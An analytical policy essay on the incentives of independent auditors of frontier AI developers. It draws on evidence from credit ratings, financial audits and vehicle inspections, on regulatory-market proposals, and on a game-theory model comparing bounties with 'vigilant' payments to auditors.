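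These rules apply to financial audits, but they give a sense of how far AI auditing is from what accountants consider safe. An auditor with no other income would need at least seven equal clients to stay within the limit, because seven would each provide 14.3 percent of its fees, while six would each provide 16.7 percent. Even if it served all six signatories of the Accord, it would be over the limit.

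To keep each frontier client at or below 15 percent of its total fees, an auditor with three equal frontier clients would need to earn at least 55 percent from other work, and an auditor with one would need at least 85 percent. A specialist evaluator would find this much other work hard to get, but a large consulting or cybersecurity firm might already have enough other clients.

The threshold falls gradually as the fee share falls, so auditors don't suddenly become honest at the limit. With *L* at 0.6, a fee share of 15 percent corresponds to a threshold of 9 percent, and moving from six clients to seven lowers the threshold only from 10 to about 8.6 percent. A limit on fee share is useful mainly because outsiders can check the share, whereas nobody can observe *q* directly.

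A large firm can also meet the limit while the people doing the audit still depend on a large client. In the data that Reynolds and Francis used, the largest client of each of the five biggest accounting firms made up less than 0.2 percent of the firm's business, measured by the sales of the companies it audited. But in the local offices that signed the audit reports, the average client made up about 8 percent of the office's business. Losing a large client could mean redundancies and lower pay for the partners there. The AI practice of a big consulting firm may be in a similar position. If one developer provides half of the practice's work, its partners have much to lose, even though losing that developer would barely affect the firm as a whole.

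The fees an auditor earns from a developer for other services also affect its incentives. A developer could threaten to end a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture, which may be worth far more than an audit fee.

### How auditors treat their important clients

The closest test of Frenkel's argument comes from the market for structured debt, which bundles mortgages or other loans into securities. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, asked whether agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. They studied 672 deals in Europe and North America between 1999 and 2011, using 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency that rated it. Because each deal contains several securities with different ratings, they converted each rating into the extra interest that investors typically demanded for it, then averaged across the deal.

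An increase of one standard deviation in the business an issuer shared with an agency was associated with a rating 41 percent better than the sample average on this measure. Efing and Hau controlled for late payments on the underlying loans and for protections such as cash reserves. They could also control for traits specific to each issuer, such as skill or reputation, because issuers split their business among the agencies in different proportions. For example, Bank of America gave S&P 76 percent more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two agencies about the same amount.

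The favours were larger for complex deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006. This fits the honesty condition, since complexity makes a generous rating harder to spot and a boom postpones the defaults that would expose it. The causation could partly run the other way, with issuers giving more business to agencies that were already lenient towards them. That would be ratings shopping rather than fee dependence, but agencies would still profit from leniency.

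Efing and Hau compare their results with earlier work by He, Qian and Strahan, which looked at prices instead of ratings and found that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage-backed securities from issuers with a large market share. Investors may have suspected the rating agencies of favouring those issuers and wanted compensation for the risk. If so, some buyers could partly detect the inflated ratings, but that didn't help anyone who took the ratings at face value.

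The US government's lawsuit against S&P illustrates how commercial pressure can influence ratings. According to an internal memorandum that Efing and Hau quote from the case, staff who managed the commercial relationship with clients had a role in discussing rating criteria. A lenient criterion helps a client without requiring any analyst to falsify a result. AI evaluators face a similar risk when they agree with a developer on which tests to run or what counts as a serious failure.

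Reynolds and Francis reached the opposite conclusion about accounting firms. They measured how important each of 6,747 American companies was to the office that audited it, using data from 499 offices of the five largest firms in 1996. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 received a going-concern warning. Clients more important to their office were more likely to receive one, after allowing for financial distress and company size. In the full sample, more important clients also had smaller accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on accounting judgements and that managers can use to make their results look better.

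Their explanation is that mistakes in auditing large clients are dangerous for the auditor, because a failure at a well-known company attracts attention and lawsuits. Reynolds and Francis calculate that a claim for just 10 percent of the market value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. In the honesty condition, *q* and *D* both rise with client size, and in this sample they rose enough to outweigh the fees.

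The study is a limited guide to AI auditing. The audit offices it covered had 13.5 publicly listed clients on average and belonged to huge firms, so they could survive losing a client much more easily than a small evaluator could. Reynolds and Francis also had no data on clients' fees, so they estimated each client's importance from its sales, and their data predate the Enron scandal. Later research on important clients has produced mixed results.

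AI auditing currently looks more like rating structured debt than like accounting in the 1990s, because the same few clients return repeatedly, the product is complex, and a bad judgement may take a long time to come to light. AI developers, like General Motors, are famous, but a client's fame protects the public only if someone can trace a failure to the auditor and penalize the auditor for it.

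### Audit shopping

The chance of losing a client, *L*, depends partly on whether the client can switch auditors. If the law requires an audit and only one auditor exists, a developer that dislikes a report cannot switch, so *L* is close to zero and the auditor risks little by being honest, even if it has few clients. If several auditors compete, a developer can look for the most lenient. With the same six developers and the illustrative *L* of 0.6, an auditor that serves only one of them needs a 60 percent chance of exposure before honesty is in its interest, while the only auditor in a compulsory system, where *L* is close to zero, needs almost none.

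Vehicle inspections are useful for studying auditors' incentives because inspectors have many customers and governments often fix the price. Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car passed by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Since 93 percent of cars passed overall, this increase meant that garages passed roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Garages that tested only their own organisation's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby.

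Motorists paid only $11 or $27 for the test, depending on the area, but repair work could be worth over $2,000 a year for a single car. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. This is a reason for some caution about firms now entering AI auditing, especially those that hope to sell developers other services.

A garage has hundreds of customers and depends on none of them, yet earlier studies cited by Bennett and colleagues estimate that inspectors in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Low fee dependence therefore isn't enough to keep an auditor honest when exposure is very unlikely, because *q* can fall below even the low threshold of an auditor with many clients.

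Competition has a much larger effect where there was none before. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each local market. About half of the markets had a single firm. They used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare the same firms and vehicles before and after a competitor arrived. The competitor's entry raised the overall pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions tests alone rose about 5 points from 90 percent, so inspectors rejected about half as many polluting cars as before.

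Most of this change happened when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added only a little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where garages already had plenty of rivals. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, another crowded market, they found virtually no effect. Firms in Chile also became more lenient at least six months before a new competitor opened, apparently to build a reputation for easy passes. This is close to what Frenkel's model predicts.

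In Barahona and colleagues' theory, two competing firms either both report honestly or both cheat. They share a fixed number of customers, so both would be better off if neither took the risk of cheating. But an honest firm loses customers to a lenient rival, and in practice the firms did not manage to both stay honest. Tougher enforcement may not solve this, because a regulator has more trouble identifying a cheating firm when every firm has a similar pass rate.

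If AI auditing works in the same way, going from one auditor to two matters most. Connecticut's limit of five approved IVOs would then do little to discourage shopping, and assigning auditors to developers might do more. The comparison is imperfect, though, because drivers suffer very little from their own car's exhaust, while developers have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. In Chile, air pollution rose by about 20 percent after a competitor entered, but traffic accidents did not increase, even though pass rates on safety checks had also risen. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers who passed but learned of a dangerous fault repaired it later or drove more carefully. A developer might likewise fix a problem that its auditor left out of the report, though it has less reason to if the harm would fall mostly on other people.

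Credit ratings offer a further test, since a third large agency, Fitch, challenged two established ones, Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch's share grew more, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative about bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch had a low share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer ("investment grade"), compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a high share.

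Shopping in the strict sense can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn also consider a different mechanism, in which an agency stays accurate to protect its future profits. Competition would reduce those profits, so the agency would have less to lose if its inaccurate ratings were exposed. On this view, a concentrated market of auditors has an advantage even if clients never switch.

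Later research disputes the result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt, the effect seems to depend on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient to win business, though pressure from regulators weakened this tendency. The evidence from vehicle inspections is stronger, particularly in Chile, where government decisions about entry changed competition sharply.

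### Whether a few developers are easier to inspect

Having few developers may also help auditors, because scarce experts can examine each one more closely. For example, if 60 specialists were divided evenly among six developers, each developer would have a team of ten, compared with two if there were 30 developers. A team of two could hardly cover cybersecurity, biology, model training and company decision-making. Auditors who return to the same company also learn how its systems work and where to look for problems.

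Closer inspection helps, but mainly by raising the chance that the auditor finds a problem. Suppose it raises that chance from 0.6 to 0.9, and that the auditor originally reports half of the problems it finds. Audit quality, meaning the chance that a problem is both found and reported, starts at 0.3. It still falls if greater dependence on the client brings the chance of reporting below one third. The benefit of closer inspection therefore depends on keeping the auditor independent.

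A second advantage is visibility, which can raise *q*. Journalists, researchers and governments can follow six companies more closely than 60, and a serious failure at any of the six would be major news. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can also examine models from a handful of developers, so a private auditor that hides a problem risks a government tester finding it. Barahona and colleagues report that state inspectors in California rejected cars more than twice as often as private garages did, which is how researchers could tell that the garages were being lenient.

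When a developer uses several evaluators, they can check each other in the same way. If there are three and one gives a false pass, either of the others could expose it. Each would need about an 11 percent chance of finding and publishing the problem to bring the total chance of exposure to 20 percent, the threshold for an auditor with three clients. This calculation assumes the two act independently. If both are afraid of losing the same client, the total chance is lower.

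Famous clients don't guarantee exposure, however. A safety problem first has to come to light, either by causing visible harm or because someone else discovers it. Outsiders then have to learn that the auditor had given a clean report. If, for illustration, the first step has a 30 percent chance and the second 50 percent, the chance of exposure, *q*, is 15 percent. In the simplest version of the calculation, that is enough to keep an auditor with six clients honest, but not one with three. The Accord makes it harder for outsiders to learn about the clean report because it doesn't require companies to publish their audits.

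Having few developers also makes it harder to detect leniency from an auditor's record. If there are six developers and each has a 20 percent chance of a serious problem, a perfectly honest and competent auditor would still pass all six about 26 percent of the time, so six clean reports are weak evidence of leniency. With 20 developers, the same auditor would pass them all only about 1 percent of the time, so 20 clean reports would look suspicious. Researchers were able to find cheating in vehicle inspections because they had millions of tests to compare. With six developers, they would have to examine the evidence behind each audit.

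## Government rewards for auditors: payment for catching problems or for preventing them

An auditor that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient. A government could weaken that reason by paying auditors itself. A bounty for each unsafe company caught would stop paying auditors once they were good enough to deter companies from being unsafe, because there would be nobody left to catch. A better scheme is to pay auditors continuously and take the money back when they miss a serious problem. In theory, this works well in a market with 50 AI companies and less well in a market with ten, and it depends on the government being able to find what the auditors missed.

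### Regulatory markets

The IVOs in recent American laws and bills come from Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments set the outcomes regulation should achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits, would develop ways of achieving those outcomes and apply for a licence. Every company that builds or uses the technology would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later.

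Under the proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark, private regulators are supposed to compete on price and efficiency but not on leniency. To keep its licence, a regulator has to show that its methods achieve the outcome the government requires, and the government checks this with its own tests and audits. Clark worked at OpenAI when he and Hadfield made the proposal and now works at Anthropic. Such a market would regulate both companies.

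In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) apply the scheme to frontier models and biological weapons. Governments would set a date by which developers must hire a licensed firm to attack their models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming). A group of experts would license firms whose tests justify high confidence that nobody can get a model to help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and could add specific measurements as the science improves.

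Hadfield and Andrew Freedman of Fathom later discussed the idea on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. According to Fathom's summary, they explored how competition between private certifiers could create a "race to the top" in safety standards. In the more guarded 2020 proposal, Clark and Hadfield warned that without strong government oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards, roughly as happened with vehicle inspections in Chile.

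### A model of auditors and AI companies

Clark and Hadfield rely mainly on the threat of losing a licence to keep regulators honest. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, asked what would happen if the government also paid them. Their game-theory model has four steps:

1. The government announces a reward for each company that an auditor oversees. It can't tell good auditors from bad ones in advance.
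2. Each auditor chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality auditor has a 0.6 chance of detecting an unsafe company, and a low-quality auditor has no chance.
3. Companies see what the auditor chose. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality auditor.
4. An auditor that catches an unsafe company makes it slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

Without a government reward, a high-quality auditor makes a net profit of −1 and a low-quality auditor makes zero, so auditors choose low quality. Good tools and staff are expensive, and Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to auditors who will judge them favourably. Paying every auditor the same amount doesn't help, because low-quality auditors still make 1 more.

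The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), keeps the payoffs, the main parameter values and the conclusions. It calls private regulators "auditors" and bounties "adversarial incentives", and it adds an appendix that tests several of the assumptions.

The companies are racing to develop a new AI capability. Skipping safety makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would cost it the prize. In the central example, unsafe companies work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and face a 60 percent risk of disaster. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a company's rival is unsafe. With a low-quality auditor, the company earns 30 if it is unsafe too, but −1 if it pays for safety and loses the race. With a high-quality auditor, it earns 39 if it is safe and only about 25 if it is unsafe, because the auditor may slow down unsafe companies. Companies in this example therefore tend to be safe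 only when the auditor is high-quality.

Auditing can help most in what Bova and colleagues call the "dilemma zone", where companies choose to be unsafe although they would earn more in total if they were all safe. If unsafe companies are *s* times as fast and nobody audits them, the zone covers disaster risks between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, that means risks between 33 and 78 percent. (Both versions print the underlying inequalities the other way round, but their own example would then fall outside the zone.)

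### What each reward pays

Bova and colleagues compare two kinds of reward. Under a bounty, the government pays an auditor only for catching an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", the government always pays, but takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table shows the auditor's profit per company when the reward is 1.2, as in the papers' main example.

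| What companies do | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant, high-quality auditor | Vigilant, low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −1 + 1.2 × 0.6 = −0.28 | 0 | −1 + 1.2 × 0.36 = −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 0 |

The 0.36 is the detection rate squared. Neither version explains the square, but it would make sense if an auditor watches two competing companies and keeps its payment only if it catches both. If the government withdrew the payment separately for each company, the figure would be −0.28 instead of −0.57, and low-quality auditing would still pay better when companies are always unsafe.

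The bottom row matters most because it describes companies that respond to the auditor. An auditor that can predict their response will compare the two profits in that row. Low quality earns it zero under either reward. High quality earns it −1 under the bounty, so it chooses low quality and the companies are unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, high quality earns it 0.2, so it chooses high quality and the companies are safe.

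### Why bounties collapse

A larger bounty doesn't solve the problem. When companies respond to a good auditor by becoming safe, the auditor catches nobody, so even with a bounty of 100, it receives nothing to cover the 1 it spent on quality.

A bounty can attract good auditors for a while if many companies are unsafe. In the papers' example, it would have to be above 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to cover the cost of quality even if every company were unsafe. Auditors would then invest in better tools, companies would notice and become safe, and the auditors would stop investing because they had lost their income. Companies could then become unsafe again. The result is worse if low-quality auditors can sometimes detect a problem, because they collect bounties from companies that have become less careful, while high-quality auditors collect none.

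Bova and colleagues also give two practical objections. Auditors may exaggerate or invent problems to earn a bounty, especially when real ones are rare, and a hostile relationship could make it harder for auditors and companies to agree on what the risks are. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty need not involve government money. Auditors would face much the same incentive if clients and regulators gave the most trust to those who had caught the most problems, and that trust brought in more work.

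Many technology companies run "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and these seem to work well. Bova argues that they differ from audits because the company itself offers the money and faces no penalty when someone finds a flaw, so it has no reason to change its behaviour depending on who is looking.

### When vigilant payment works

For a vigilant incentive to work, high quality has to pay better than low quality when companies respond to the auditor. If *g* is the reward and *p* is a low-quality auditor's chance of detecting an unsafe company, the condition is

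*g* − 1 > *gp*², or *g* > 1/(1 − *p*²).

If low-quality auditors detect nothing, the reward only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of quality. If they have a 0.5 chance of detecting a problem, they keep the payment more often, so the reward has to exceed 1.33. Mixing the two schemes is risky. Bova finds that the vigilant incentive is slightly less effective when bounties make up 10 percent of the reward, but at 20 percent good auditing collapses.

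The analysis so far assumes that auditors predict what companies will do. Bova and colleagues also studied a market in which nobody looks ahead, and each of 50 auditors and 50 companies sometimes tries something new or copies a more successful peer. Under bounties, such a market gets stuck with low-quality auditors and unsafe companies. Under vigilant incentives, auditors in the dilemma zone are often but not always high-quality. This is because, as the table shows, if companies get into the habit of being safe whatever the auditor does, an auditor can raise its profit from 0.2 to 1.2 by lowering its quality. Unsafe behaviour then returns, and auditors start losing their payments before they invest in quality again.

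A more serious limitation is that the government in the model always discovers when an auditor has missed an unsafe company. In practice it will miss some cases too. If it has a chance *q* of discovering them and low-quality auditors detect nothing, a low-quality auditor keeps its reward with probability 1 − *q*, and the condition becomes *g* > 1/*q*. This extension isn't in either version of the paper, but it follows directly from their payoffs. With a 50 percent chance of discovery the reward has to exceed 2, and with a 15 percent chance it has to exceed 6.7. (These chances are illustrative.)

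Governments have sometimes been very bad at checking private inspectors. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers do much of their own safety certification, an arrangement that came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 government report which found that one official, responsible for nearly 400 people doing this work, had reviewed nine of them in a year. If AI auditors were checked as rarely, a vigilant incentive would be little better than an unconditional payment.

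Existing laws and bills mostly leave developers to pay their auditors, so they contain no reward of this kind. A licence could have a similar effect if auditing is profitable, because an IVO that loses its licence after missing a serious problem also loses future profit. To deter poor work, that loss has to outweigh what the IVO saves by doing it.

### Overregulation and direct regulation

Good auditors also slow companies down in cases where, according to the model, society would prefer them to take the risk, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. They find that a detection rate of about 0.6 best balances reducing risk against avoiding delay. A higher rate causes more overregulation, and a lower one leaves more of the dilemma zone unsafe.

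A very large reward has a similar drawback, because it keeps auditors investing in quality even when companies won't change their behaviour. With the payoffs in the table, this would require a reward of about 2.8. Bova reports that it already happens with a reward of 2, which is consistent with the payoffs only if the government withdraws the money one company at a time.

The word "overregulation" can mislead here because the basic model equates the good of society with the sum of the companies' payoffs and assumes that a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. Bova and colleagues use large language models as an example, supposing a disaster risk of around 50 percent and a fourfold speed advantage from neglecting safety. With that advantage, the dilemma zone starts only at a risk of 75 percent, so they conclude that auditing would mainly bring overregulation. The model leaves out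 people outside the companies, few of whom would accept an even chance of disaster in return for faster progress.

Including harm to other people changes the conclusion. If that harm is large, for example a fifth of the social benefit of having new AI capabilities as soon as possible, auditing improves welfare much more often and overregulation is no longer an important concern. Larger rewards and higher detection rates are then justified. Auditing also does better if companies recognise that one company's disaster would hurt them all, for instance by provoking a government backlash.

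Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government agency that inspects companies directly and has the same detection rate. The agency reduces risk more because it never lets its quality slip, so it deters all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, while private auditors deter only some. But it also penalises companies outside the zone, where private auditors mostly give up because they can't change what companies do and the government stops paying them. The researchers conclude that private auditors are the better choice when nobody knows how large the risks are.

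That conclusion depends heavily on the comparison leaving out harm to the public. If a disaster would hurt many people outside the company, an auditor that gives up when companies refuse to be safe looks much less attractive than an agency that keeps going. On the other hand, the assumption of equal detection rates favours the agency, since the case for regulatory markets is that private firms can hire better experts and develop better tools. Bova and colleagues don't see private auditors as a replacement for government, because vigilant incentives require the government to monitor AI companies itself.

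### What changes with five developers

Clark and Hadfield imagined a much larger market than frontier AI, with perhaps five or ten private regulators overseeing 1,000 companies. One of their more hopeful examples is an international audit programme for medical devices, which by August 2018 had 14 auditing organisations for 2,711 manufacturers, an average of nearly 200 each. Frontier AI has up to a dozen potential clients and about five experienced private evaluators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and has to fear losing them.

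The 50 companies and 50 auditors in Bova and colleagues' model are also far from the numbers in the real market, and the journal version tests smaller ones. Vigilant incentives still reduce risk with about ten AI companies, but by less. High-quality auditors are more common where the risks are low and less common where they are needed, and Bova warns that auditing may no longer be enough to protect society. Cutting the number of auditors to about ten makes no difference. But auditors in the model don't compete for clients, and Bova expects that competition would make good auditors even rarer in a market with few auditors.

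Neither version tests a market of five companies, but their formula for imitation suggests that the problem would be worse there. Companies in the model sometimes copy a rival that is doing badly, and in a large market such mistakes rarely spread to everyone. Suppose a strategy always earns 10 less than the alternative and one company tries it. At the papers' rate of learning, the chance that every other company ends up copying it is about 1 in 100,000 with 50 companies, 3.5 percent with ten and 13 percent with five. Companies' behaviour in a small market therefore depends more on chance and less on the government's incentives.

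Bova and colleagues concede in a footnote that large companies may be more forward-looking and rational than small ones and less likely to imitate their peers, though they still consider imitation a useful first approximation. Bounties also fail when everyone predicts everyone else's response, so planning ahead doesn't make them work. One can infer that it may help vigilant incentives, because a company that thinks ahead is less likely to adopt the unconditional safety that makes auditors complacent.

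A far-sighted developer could also try to make good auditing unprofitable by staying unsafe whatever the auditor does. With the payoffs in the table, a high-quality auditor starts losing money when more than about 26 percent of its clients do this. That would take 14 clients out of 50, but only two out of five or one out of three. Most developers would have little reason to try it in the central example, where each company earns 49 if they are all safe and 30 if they are all unsafe, but a developer that expected to win an unsafe race might have more reason. A higher reward makes the tactic harder. With a reward of 2, the auditor could tolerate up to 78 percent of its clients staying unsafe. These figures are also inferences from the model, and Bova and colleagues don't discuss the tactic.

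In the model, companies can also see how good an auditor is. Real developers and governments have to judge partly from its record, which reveals little when there are so few clients. If one of five developers is unsafe, a high-quality auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of catching nobody, which would give it the same record as an auditor that detects nothing. The chance of still having caught nobody falls below 10 percent only after three such rounds, and by then the AI models would be different and the auditor's tools might be out of date. If developers can't tell that an auditor is good, they have less reason to behave better when it audits them.

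### Bargaining over the reward

Bova and colleagues assume that the government sets the reward and auditors cannot negotiate it. That is reasonable if the government can easily find another auditor, but when only a few organisations can do the work, one of them could ask for more. Suppose that high-quality auditing of one developer is worth 5 to the government and costs the auditor 1. A replaceable auditor would accept slightly more than 1, while an irreplaceable one that split the gain of 4 equally with the government would get 3. The extra money isn't entirely wasted, because an auditor with a larger reward has more to lose. A reward of 3 would be enough to deter it from cutting corners as long as the government had at least a one in three chance of discovering what it missed.

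Having few developers also raises the cost of each audit. In the model, quality costs 1 per client, but much of the real cost comes from developing tests and hiring specialists, which an auditor must pay for however many clients it has. If these fixed costs total 50, an auditor with 50 clients needs a reward just above 1 for each, while an auditor with five needs just above 10. The government's total bill is the same in both cases. But if five auditors serve one developer each and all develop their own tools, the government pays for those tools five times. A market with five developers may therefore be too small to support several good auditors without generous public funding.

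Developers can also bargain with auditors, and they have far more money than most auditors do. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that if being first to a new capability is valuable enough, a developer could offer an auditor more for its approval than any government would pay the auditor to be vigilant.

### Whether the government would take the money back

A vigilant incentive fails if auditors don't believe the government will withdraw it. Clark and Hadfield saw this problem in credit ratings. From 1973, the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised a few agencies as official raters, and many financial rules came to depend on their ratings. After the agencies' failures in the 2008 financial crisis, this dependence made a threat to remove an agency's approved status hard to believe. There are now ten approved agencies, but Moody's and S&P still dominate. Hadfield and Clark conclude that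 governments need enough competing regulators to make the threat credible, and suggest limiting each one's market share if necessary.

Applying this lesson to payments for AI auditors is an inference. Suppose the government discovers a missed problem with probability *q* and, if it does, takes the money back with probability *w*. High quality then pays only if *g* > 1/(*qw*). If both probabilities are 50 percent, the reward has to exceed 4, instead of 1 when both are certain. A government might easily have a low *w*, because few AI auditors are available to replace one that it punishes.

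A threat to take back one payment may be easier to believe than a threat to revoke a licence, because it is less drastic. But a small specialist with three clients might not survive the loss, as a large consulting firm would. The government might then let the specialist keep the payment, even though this is the auditor whose work it most needed to improve.

If the government's own testers could reliably find unsafe behaviour at all five companies, they would already be doing much of the auditors' job. Private auditors would then be useful mainly for the extra staff, tools and access they bring, and the government would have to choose between paying them rewards and hiring more testers of its own.

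## First-mover advantage and the pressure it puts on audits

An audit takes time, and a developer that waits for one may see a rival release its model first. How much this matters depends on whether being first brings a lasting advantage. In AI the advantage seems modest, since business customers moved quickly between the leading developers in 2026. But even a modest advantage makes delay expensive when a lot of money is at stake. In one model of competition among three equal developers, a three-month delay to only one of them costs it $4.8 billion for every $100 billion at stake, while an equal delay to all three leaves their relative positions unchanged.

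### What counts as a first-mover advantage

A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain a company gets from reaching a market or capability before its rivals. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) describes four ways an early company can gain this advantage. It can keep its technology to itself, buy up scarce resources, make it hard for customers to switch, or benefit from network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. If none of these applies, rivals catch up and the company gains only what it earned in the meantime.

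A developer can be large without having a first-mover advantage. Meta already had a billion monthly AI users early in 2026 but reached the frontier only in October, with a model called Muse Wonder, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. A developer whose model is the best for six weeks has a first-mover advantage only if it keeps some benefit, such as customers or chips, after a rival overtakes it.

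It is hard to tell how much being first causes success, because a skilled company may be both early and successful. Samsung was first with several generations of memory chips, and it funded each new lead with the high profits from the last one. But it could start doing this only because it had already used a lot of outside money to build strong technical skills.

First-mover advantages also fade. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterwards. They warn that managers often treat the advantage as inevitable, as many internet companies did in the 1990s. This belief can put pressure on audits even when it is wrong, because a developer that expects to lose the market by waiting will resist a delay.

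### Evidence from the AI market

OpenAI was once the clear leader among businesses, but Anthropic overtook it in May 2026. That month, 41 percent of the American companies in Ramp's spending data paid for Anthropic's products and 39 percent paid for OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). By October, Anthropic's share was 44.8 percent and OpenAI's was 40.6 percent, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). SpaceXAI, a much later entrant, had only 6.3 percent, but it had gained 2.2 percentage points in a month.

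Spending followed a different pattern from customer numbers. Among about 120,000 businesses in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Anthropic's share of combined spending on Anthropic and OpenAI fell from three quarters early in the year to about half in September. *AI价格战升温* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays these figures from the Wall Street Journal and attributes the change partly to OpenAI's cheaper models. Anthropic had also resisted giving discounts, which gave OpenAI a chance to win business, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. Both datasets overrepresent technology companies, which may switch providers more readily than other businesses.

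Many customers don't need to switch because they already use several models. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of a fairly tech-savvy group, 82.4 percent of respondents used at least two chat models and 52.9 percent used at least three. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter also commonly use several models, and that adoption of a new model levels off within weeks.

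There is also some evidence of lock-in. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey of businesses that build AI agents. Of the 75 that had OpenAI's tools, 52 used them as their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's. A business that has built its agents on one platform would have to redo some of that work to leave. But the sample is small, and a survey from a single month can't show whether these customers stay. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) adds that stored data and tools made for a particular model can make customers dependent on one provider, although software that routes requests between models may make switching easier.

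Customers can also be slow to leave even when switching is technically simple. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, which found that closed models processed about 80 percent of the text. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while open models cost $0.23 and achieved about 90 percent of the performance. Customers may have stayed with closed models out of habit, or because they were willing to pay for better performance. Some do switch when the saving is large enough, as the startup Lindy reportedly did when it moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

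The remaining possibility is that early revenue pays for the computing power needed to build the next leading model, much as Samsung reinvested its profits. So far, investors seem to have paid for much of that computing power. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an enormous loss, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. SpaceXAI arrived late, yet Kharazian says it has an immense advantage in computing power. AI doesn't yet look like an exception to Lieberman's observation, in the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, that buying up resources early seldom gives a company a large advantage in practice.

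A weak first-mover advantage should make developers less inclined to cut corners, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, acknowledge. It doesn't remove the pressure, though. They point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead and nobody reaches a finishing line. A developer then has a reason to hurry at every release. If a company earning $40 billion a year lost a tenth of its sales during a three-month delay, it would lose $1 billion even if every customer came back afterwards. (The lost tenth is illustrative.)

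### When skipping safety brings speed

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the first company to complete *W* development steps wins a large prize, *B*. A safe company completes one step per round and pays a small cost for safety, while an unsafe one avoids that cost and moves *s* times as fast. Unsafe companies risk a disaster that wipes out their gains, with probability *p* if they are unsafe throughout. Companies also earn a smaller benefit each round, and an unsafe company that is found out loses that round's benefit.

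If the prize is large and the race is short, the smaller benefits hardly matter. Two safe companies share the prize after *W* rounds, so each gets *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two unsafe companies finish sooner, and each expects (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*) per round. An unsafe company racing a safe one takes the whole prize and expects (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* per round.

Suppose *B*/*W* is 100, unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Each company's expected gain per round is then:

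| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Company is unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

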